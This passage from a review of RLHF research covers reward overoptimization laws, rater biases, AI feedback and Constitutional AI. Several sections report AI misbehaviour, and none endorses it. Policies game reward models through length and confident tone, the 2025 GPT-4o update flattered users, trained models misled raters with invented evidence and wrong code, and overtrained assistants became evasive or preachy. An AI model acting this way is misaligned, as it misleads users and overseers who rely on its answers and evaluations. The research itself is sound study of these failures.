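This is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

At that distance, α − β log d equals β, so the peak's height is βd. The gain returns to zero when log d = α/β, which is at e times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

With hypothetical values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20.

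| KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.39 |
| 148 | 0.00 |
| 200 | −0.42 |

Under this law, whatever the values of α and β, a policy that stops at a quarter of the best KL divergence gets 85% of the maximum gain, while one that goes to four times the best KL divergence gets only 61%. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore loses less by stopping too early than by overshooting by the same factor.

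KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods, though. With best-of-n, it grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also change in ways that increase the KL divergence without affecting either reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although the gold reward peaked higher with reinforcement learning.

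### What moved the peak

Larger proxy reward models allowed more optimization before the gold reward fell. For reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant as the proxy grew, while β fell smoothly. The peak in gold reward depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest fall in β can make the peak much higher and move it to a much larger KL divergence. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to about 106 and raises the maximum gain from 0.90 to 1.55.

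More data also helped, although the effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold reward, but training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, even if one was larger and the other had more data.

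Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less, but the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was about the same. It is somewhat reassuring that the larger policy did not exploit the proxy's mistakes sooner, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also warned that a much more capable system might actively manipulate its reward model, in which case these laws could break down.

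The KL penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, but it didn't change the gold reward at any given divergence, so it acted like early stopping. It did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two rewards. Gao and colleagues thought this result might depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also limits the size of each update, which slows the policy's drift even without a KL penalty.

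### Why noise alone doesn't make quality fall

A simple explanation for overoptimization is that choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold reward X plus an independent error Z, and that both have an average of zero. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score s is

s × Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

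If the errors vary as much as the true quality does, half of the difference between a score and the average reflects true quality, so an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point above average in true quality. The proxy overstates the improvement by more as the score rises.

But the fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold reward. Noise of this kind makes optimization less effective but never makes further optimization harmful. Gao and colleagues proved that nearly the same formula holds if X is normal and the errors stay within a very small range. The measured gold reward did fall, so the decline must have had another cause.

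If huge scoring errors are rare but still much more common than hugely good answers, the highest scores will mostly belong to mediocre answers whose scores are far too high. Selecting for ever higher scores would then bring expected quality back down towards the starting average.

Gao and colleagues thought the main cause was that optimization takes the policy outside the proxy's training data, where score tracks quality less closely. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and a policy will keep adding words long after they stop helping. OpenAI had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. On this interpretation, selection on noise lowers α, while failures on unfamiliar answers account for most of β. Stiennon's reward model was open to both problems because its bias towards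 length could make it misjudge two ordinary summaries and also reward absurdly long ones.

### Fresh comparisons and several reward models

Early stopping limits the damage from over-optimization but leaves the reward model unchanged. Retraining it on comparisons of the policy's latest answers can correct some of its mistakes.

Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Each round gains (d/k)[α − β log(d/k)], and adding up the k rounds gives

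R = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

In the invented example, covering the distance to the original peak in four rounds would raise the gain from 0.90 to 2.14. That estimate is probably too high. It assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be added together, and the researchers tested neither assumption. Answers also become harder to tell apart as they improve, so later rounds should add less.

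Anthropic updated its models with fresh data about once a week and has better evidence that this helps. Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings and the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. The first policy's comparisons all came from early models. The second's came in equal parts from early models, best-of-n sampling and models already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the benefit did not come merely from having more data.

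Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by using the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty when the scores differ widely. If five reward models each had an independent 10% chance of overrating a particular bad answer, there would be a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five overrated it. But if the models share the mistake, taking the lowest score doesn't help. Anthropic's test with two reward models has the same weakness.

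*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) lists reward model ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimization, citing Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023). The limitation is in the title of the Eisenstein paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

### Training without a separate reward model

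Since 2023 many developers have skipped the separate reward model and trained the policy directly on comparisons, with a method called direct preference optimization. It uses the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, in which the policy π is the starting model π₀ with its answers reweighted by reward. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

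β is the strength of the KL penalty. The last term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so the policy's own probabilities can replace the reward model's scores in the training loss.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that quality under these methods also rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The policy still has to generalize from a limited set of comparisons, and it can do so wrongly even without a separate reward model to exploit.

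### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues never found a clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. They start by assuming that the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For large n, the best of n random answers is on average about σ√(2 log n) better than a typical one. Picking it moves the policy by a KL divergence of roughly log n nats, so even perfect selection gains only about σ√(2 × KL). This accounts for the early part of Gao's curves, where the gold reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

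The comparisons set another limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this model, give no information about any others. Even if they revealed the best of those answers, the gain would be only about σ√(2 log 2M). Leaving out constants, and a factor for how many of the answers suit a given prompt, the best possible gain is proportional to

√min(log M, KL)

Once the KL divergence exceeds roughly log M, further optimization has nothing left to gain.

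In this model, quality levels off at the limit instead of falling, because the theoretical reward model scores every answer at its expected quality given the comparisons. If the comparisons give no information about an answer, it gets an average score, so optimization doesn't push the policy towards it. Trained reward models often give unfamiliar answers high scores, which would explain why quality falls in practice. Combining several reward models cautiously should bring the scores closer to the theoretical ones, if the models make different mistakes.

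To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. The results were similar when they reweighted the sampled answers, which imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning, and when they added enough noise to change about a third of the labels.

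A law using log M instead of its square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the exact form is uncertain. Both forms imply steeply diminishing returns. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M by 22% and its square root by only 11%. Aouad and colleagues did not test the law on human preferences or on policies trained with reinforcement learning.

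For the roughly 65,000 comparisons in Stiennon's study, log M is about 11 nats, not far below the 14 and 18 nats at which the main policies stopped. This may be a coincidence, because the law omits constants and reinforcement learning uses KL divergence less efficiently than best-of-n.

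## What did training exploit in the human raters?

A reward model can mislead a policy by mispredicting the raters, for example by giving a high score to a strange answer they would have rated low, or by correctly predicting their mistakes. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind reduces only the mispredictions, so it would not have corrected the 2019 raters' preference for copied sentences.

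Suppose 60% of raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a plainer correct one. With unlimited comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward model would score the wrong answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. Reinforcement learning then magnifies that lead. If the policy was equally likely to write either answer before training and β is 0.1, the optimal policy would be about 58 times as likely to write the wrong one.

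### Longer answers

Length bias involves both human error and reward model error. In Stiennon and colleagues' test of edited summaries, the larger reward model's preference for the improved version was about 20 points weaker when the edit had made the summary shorter. People's preference was 8 points weaker, so the other 12 points are the reward model's error. The 8 points may not all be bias, because a cut may improve a summary less obviously than an addition does.

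Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gained in training came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. The WebGPT comparisons came from paid raters, the second set were inferred from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and the third came from synthetic dialogues in which a model was prompted to write a better and a worse reply. The researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared rewards within each group before and after training, because a gain within a group could not come from longer answers.

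| Comparisons | Average tokens before / after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | How often the preferred answer was the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 / 230 | 2% | 55.7% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 / 257 | 53% | 59.6% |
| Synthetic dialogues | 59 / 94 | 27% | 63.1% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

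WebGPT's raters only slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward model trained on their choices strongly favoured them. Among eight answers to the same question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked its predictions during training and found that its confidence stayed low on most pairs. When its confidence was high, whether the prediction was right or wrong, it usually favoured the longer answer, since length was an easy pattern to learn from otherwise difficult data.

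Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. On WebGPT questions, a policy trained on this formula beat the supervised model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On the synthetic dialogues, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were language models, which may have a length bias. But length alone did not determine their judgments, since the longest of eight supervised answers won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though these answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding, so the policy had to write more descriptively to reach the target.

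Changing the data sometimes helped. When the researchers balanced the Stack Exchange comparisons so that longer answers no longer had an advantage, the policy wrote shorter answers than the supervised model, and the judges preferred them to answers from standard training 57% of the time. The same balancing reduced the WebGPT reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. It hardly weakened the correlation with length on the synthetic dialogues.

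### Claims that nobody checked

Bai and colleagues told Anthropic's crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. The crowdworkers still often preferred answers with broken links, even though they could have checked the links by trying them. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking. They had selected crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model and had not tested how well they judged its answers.

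The raters were wrong about the broken links, but a second case at Anthropic is harder to classify. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model chose the better answer 86% of the time, above the 75% that another research group had reported for the average person. It was confidently wrong on three comparisons, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the higher-scoring answer explained American presidential elections but gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win.

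The crowdworkers might also have chosen the misleading answer, or the reward model may have mispredicted their judgment. It had trained only on answers written by models, whereas Anthropic's researchers had written this one themselves.

### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked one group of crowdworkers to score 900 texts for overall quality and another to mark ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a policy trained on such scores might gain more by never refusing than by getting its facts right.

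The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously. To estimate the true error rate, they marked errors in a subset of 300 answers themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. The crowdworkers also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. The researchers acknowledged that their own marks were not strictly unbiased.

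Raters did not keep their judgments separate even when asked about one kind of error at a time. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different prompt from the one shown. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspected that people form a general impression first and let it influence every later mark. A written list of criteria would not by itself prevent this influence.

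There is less evidence that RLHF exploits people's trust in a confident tone. Assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, but this may be because good answers sound more confident. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model trained on preference scores without reinforcement learning. The two models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

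### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. Optimizing against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful and more sycophantic.

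On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

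Before the release, the update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have changed the decision, because the ratings correctly recorded what users liked at the time. It is uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy, because OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated their effect from that of the other changes.

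Users rating their own conversations usually have a greater personal stake in being agreed with than paid raters reading someone else's. The GPT-4o episode is therefore stronger evidence about rewards from users than about the paid comparisons used in most earlier research.

### Wrong answers that raters approved

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch even when researchers don't set out to make the model misleading. Earlier researchers had usually induced misleading behaviour on purpose. Even Sharma's study with human judges used a prompt that told the model to deceive them.

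The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question about it, chose between two answers, and argued for its choice. In the second, a coding model of the same size wrote programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, of which there were about 34 on average.

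For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy on a reward model built for that task and another on a general reward model built from public chatbot comparisons. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the coding task, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot study typically checked a program with two or three simple tests.

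The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which model had written each answer. In the table, a false approval is a wrong answer that a rater accepted. Wen's group measured false approvals only on questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong.

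| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Mistaken judgments before / after | False approvals before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first, raters were wrong more than half the time after training.

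The trained reading models still invented evidence, but it was more convincing, and they no longer switched from one option to the other partway through an argument. The trained coding model's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and a more tangled structure, so raters relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. In one case, a program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program had passed 58.3% of the benchmark's, but its clearer layout let the rater find the mistake.

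Careless rating does not seem to explain the results. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most raters, including 90% of the programmers, still made more mistakes when judging the trained model's work. When the researchers trained models directly on correctness, more answers were correct and false approvals rose far less, so the imperfect reward was probably responsible.

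### Flaws in the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading experiment had made correct answers very hard to learn. During training, the policy received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. The critics checked these shortened passages with GPT-4o, which classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When the critics repeated the original training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

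Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model, using Llama 3.1, full passages and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but left out part of the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text was therefore a major reason the first policy had not become more accurate. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the corrected policy's remaining mistakes would also have fooled more people.

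Wen's group replied to the critique in a forum version of it, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long text. The second argument is partly right, because many raters do judge claims they cannot check. But it does not justify hiding the passage from the policy, because without the passage the policy could improve little except its persuasiveness.

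The human results still hold for the models the raters judged. Arguments optimized against a reward model that could not check them also persuaded people who had only three minutes to check them. The reading experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when correct answers can also earn reward.

The programming result is less vulnerable to this criticism. The training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which might have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. But the reward came from two tests rather than human preferences, so the result shows what can happen when a policy learns to satisfy the kind of check that raters make, which is only part of what happens in RLHF.

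### What better judgment cost

Instructions alone did little to correct raters' judgments. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded broken links after being told to value honesty, and Hosking's crowdworkers let a response's irrelevance affect how they judged its facts. Paying for accuracy was not enough either, since the trained models still misled Wen's readers, who earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

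The close supervision in the 2020 summarization study worked better, but it took thousands of hours of raters' time and a good deal of the researchers' own. Such supervision can bring raters' judgments closer to the researchers', but it cannot correct a mistake that the researchers also make.

None of these studies measured the effect of extra time by giving the same raters different limits. Wen's reading task gives some idea of how much time would be needed. Its correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If three to five people each read it in full, one judgment would take 45 to 75 minutes of their combined time, or 15 to 25 times one rater's three minutes. Having them answer several questions about the same passage could reduce the time per judgment.

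The evidence on whether expertise helps raters is mixed. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors that crowdworkers had missed, but only by carefully marking a few hundred answers themselves. They suggested using trained and well-motivated raters, or combining several people's judgments, but tested neither. The programmers in Wen's study knew Python well and could run the code, yet they accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Developers have also tried giving raters critiques written by models, which costs less than hiring experts but works only if the critiques are reliable.

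## Did replacing human raters with models remove the limits?

Replacing human raters with models made preference labels much cheaper and faster to collect, but did not remove the limits caused by judges' mistakes. Between 2022 and 2024, people liked policies trained on models' judgments about as much as policies trained on human judgments, and found them less harmful. Models also began to catch errors that paid reviewers missed, but they invented errors too, and training could still over-optimize policies against their judgments.

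### Critiques that help people judge

OpenAI first used models to assist raters. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned a model on human-written critiques of summaries. Raters then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, alone or with eight of the model's critiques. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without them, and the average score they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

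Raters might have accepted false criticisms, so the researchers asked people to write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted in each. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The people who had planted the flaws judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both cases (73% and 71%). The critiques therefore did help, though assisted raters still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The model's critiques were also substantially less helpful than human ones, and the researchers' measurements suggested that models could detect some flaws they did not put into words.

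Two years later, models did better than paid reviewers at finding bugs in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so the researchers knew which bugs a reviewer should find. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the bugs than these contractors did. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors caught fewer mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge.

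The critic models reported many more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but invented fewer.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference is probably because CriticGPT picked out the weaker answers, which is useful in itself. But McAleese and colleagues did not train a new policy on the corrected labels. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, and warned that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own.

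### How Constitutional AI works

Anthropic removed human raters from one part of the task. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels identifying harmful answers. They replaced those labels with a short list of written principles, called a constitution.

The researchers started with an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it often went along with harmful requests. They gave it about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommended an app. The researchers then told the assistant to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. When they told it to rewrite the answer, the new version advised against hacking.

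The researchers had the assistant critique and revise each answer four times, each time using one of 16 principles picked at random. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, and on ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, though the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked nearly as well.

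In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model, the judge, compared them using one of 16 principles, such as choosing the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers used the judge's probabilities for the two answers as the label, so a doubtful case might be labeled 60% to 40%. They trained a reward model on these labels and optimized the policy against it, as in RLHF.

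People still supplied about 135,000 helpfulness comparisons, which trained the same reward model. Human feedback had also made the original assistant helpful. People wrote about 42,000 of the harmful prompts, as well as the worked examples that showed the models what to do.

### Results and overtraining

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than an equally helpful one trained on human labels of harm. It almost never gave evasive answers, whereas the assistant trained on human labels often refused to discuss sensitive subjects.

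The two assistants were trained with different instructions as well as different judges. Anthropic had collected the human labels earlier, when it asked crowdworkers only which answer was more harmful or harmless, and they had rewarded evasion. For the new tests, it told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were harmless. The assistant trained on human labels was therefore judged by a standard its raters had never been given. The result shows that Anthropic could apply a new standard without collecting new human labels of harm, but not that models judge harm better than people given the same instructions.

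Bai and colleagues also tested whether models judge better when they reason step by step first. On 438 comparisons where the better answer was known, large models chose correctly significantly more often with this reasoning. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, came close to the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

Reasoning helped less in training. The policy trained on labels from a reasoning judge seemed slightly less harmful and slightly less helpful. The judge usually settled on one answer while reasoning, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model learns to score two answers about 4.6 points apart if the label is 99%, but only 0.4 points apart if it is 60%. Training on the extreme labels led to extreme answers, and limiting every label to between 40% and 60% gave better results.

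Too much training still made some policies respond too harshly to harmful requests, or add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. Bai and colleagues called this an instance of Goodhart's law. They reduced it by rewriting the principles to discourage preachy answers and by using many principles instead of one.

### Human and model labels on the same tasks

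*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with RLHF more directly. The Google group used the Reddit comparisons from Stiennon's study and Anthropic's comparisons for helpful and harmless dialogue. They trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. The policies trained with these reward models both started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, and human evaluators judged the results.

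| Policy and opponent | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback against supervised | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback against supervised | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback against supervised | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human feedback against supervised | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback against human feedback | 52% | 50% |

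Human and model feedback worked about equally well. On summaries, both resulting policies beat the supervised model more than half the time, but length accounts for more than half of each policy's margin above 50%.

On the harmless dialogue task, evaluators judged 88% of answers harmless from the policy trained with AI feedback, 76% from the one trained with human feedback, and 64% from the supervised model. AI feedback outperformed human feedback only on this task. Lee and colleagues did not measure how helpful these answers were, so a policy could have scored higher by refusing more often.

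The AI labels matched human choices 78% of the time on summaries, and at best 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues compared the 78% with the 73% to 77% agreement in Stiennon's study. But they had kept only the summary pairs that the human rater was very confident about, and these are easier to judge. On Stiennon's easiest comparisons, researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time.

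Asking for reasoning raised agreement on summaries by only about one percentage point. The best prompt for harmlessness used examples and no reasoning. Averaging over 16 sampled chains of reasoning lowered agreement on summaries, whereas Bai and colleagues had found a small gain from averaging five.

### Direct scoring and self-improvement

The labeler didn't need to be larger than the policy. When PaLM 2 Extra-Small supplied the labels for summaries, evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the supervised model 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the larger model supplied them. After adjusting for length, both figures were 59%. The small model agreed with people on only 62.7% of the confident pairs. If many of its mistakes were random, the reward model could average them out, which would explain why such poor labels still worked.

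Lee and colleagues also tried using the small model's scores as the reward, with no reward model in between. They asked it to rate each answer from 1 to 10 and weighted every possible rating by its probability:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge gives a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, the score is 7.4, so it can show small differences that a whole number can't. The researchers then rescaled the score to between −1 and 1.

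For summaries, the policy trained this way beat the supervised model 74% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length. Evaluators also preferred it 60% of the time to the policy whose reward model was trained on the same judge's labels. Unlike a reward model, a general-purpose judge doesn't depend on comparisons of the policy's early answers, so it is less likely to go out of date. But the judge has to score every answer during training, which takes a lot of compute if the judge is large.

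For helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model as the starting policy, yet the trained policy beat that model 66% of the time. A model can therefore learn to give answers people prefer using only its own judgments. *Self-Judge* (2024) describes a similar approach by Yuan and colleagues, who had models score answers numerically, then trained them on pairs of the scored answers with direct preference optimization over several rounds.

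### How much came from a stronger teacher

Many developers of open models used a strong model such as GPT-4 to give feedback to a smaller one. The smaller model had usually learned first by imitating answers from GPT-3.5, which is weaker than GPT-4. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether the feedback was just a roundabout way of learning from GPT-4. (This is a different Sharma from the one who led the sycophancy study.)

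In one study, researchers fine-tuned several base models on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of their prompts, then trained them on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%. In most cases, this raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points compared with imitating GPT-3.5 on all the prompts. But imitating GPT-4's answers to the same prompts did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers to imitate and the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in both roles.

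GPT-4 also judged the final answers, using the same instructions as in training. That should have favoured the models trained on its preferences, which makes the strong result for imitation more surprising.

Sharma and colleagues illustrated one possible reason with a simulation of 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers centred on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher worked better than training on even 500,000 correctly labelled comparisons of the student's answers, because the student rarely produced an answer good enough to learn from.

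Sharma and colleagues' result doesn't explain Lee's self-improvement experiment, which had no stronger teacher. It also concerns direct preference optimization on a fixed set of comparisons, and a policy that keeps generating and scoring new answers might find better ones. Sharma and colleagues warned against extending their conclusion to human feedback. For a model, unlike a person, comparing two long answers can cost more than writing one. Much of the economic case for using preferences therefore disappears when a strong model does the judging.

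### Cost and speed

Lee and colleagues estimated that labeling a pair of summaries cost $0.06 with GPT-4 at 2023 prices and $0.67 with a human rater. The GPT-4 figure includes reasoning and a second judgment with the summaries in reverse order. At these rates, labeling the roughly 65,000 comparisons in Stiennon's study would cost about $3,900 with GPT-4, instead of $43,600 with human raters. The estimate leaves out the cost of training and supervising raters, which was considerable in that study.

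AI labels are faster as well as cheaper, and Bai and colleagues expected them to automate the regular updating of reward models with fresh comparisons. Developers can also change the standard by editing a principle and running the judge again. But these advantages don't make the judge more accurate. Lee and colleagues found no benefit from adding AI labels to human ones. The policy trained on both beat the supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone.

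### Consistency

Models don't get tired or rush to finish a batch, but their judgments can depend on irrelevant details, such as the order of the options. Lee and colleagues showed models each pair of summaries twice, swapping the order the second time. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, usually the first position. PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so in 56% of pairs, almost always choosing the second.

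Position bias is fairly easy to correct by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the two judgments. If the judge favours the second position equally strongly both times, the averaged label is near 50%, which teaches the reward model very little. Averaging doesn't remove a bias towards long or confident answers, because those qualities don't change with position.

Raters' judgments also depend on the form of the question. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that, for both people and models, separate ratings of two answers disagreed with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons. Replacing human raters with models therefore doesn't settle whether to trust the ratings or the rankings.

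Using one model for every label removes the differences between raters that might have cancelled out individual quirks. Anthropic's 16 principles restored some variety and made the reward model more robust, but the same model still applied all of them.

### The judge's own ability

When judging summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people 62.7% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the largest 78.0%. Better judges can therefore raise this limit, and developers can replace a model more easily than they can retrain thousands of raters. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) describes a way to improve the feedback from a 13-billion-parameter judge. The judge first answers the question itself, then uses that answer as a reference when criticizing the others. If its answer is wrong, the judge could become more confident in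 a wrong choice.

Agreement with raters cannot show that a model judges better than they do, because the measure counts every departure from their choices as a mistake, even when the model caught a false claim they missed. The final win rates have a similar weakness, since human evaluators can miss the same things as the raters who supplied the training labels. Lee's results on summaries and helpful dialogue are good evidence that AI feedback matched ordinary human feedback, but they could not show a large improvement in accuracy if evaluators failed to notice it.

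The inserted bugs in McAleese's study are better evidence that models outperformed people at finding errors, because the researchers knew where the errors were. Contractors had also tried to choose bugs that a model would miss at least one time in three. The result applies to short programs and to reviewers from OpenAI's usual pool. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely outperform the models.

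### Errors that judge and policy share

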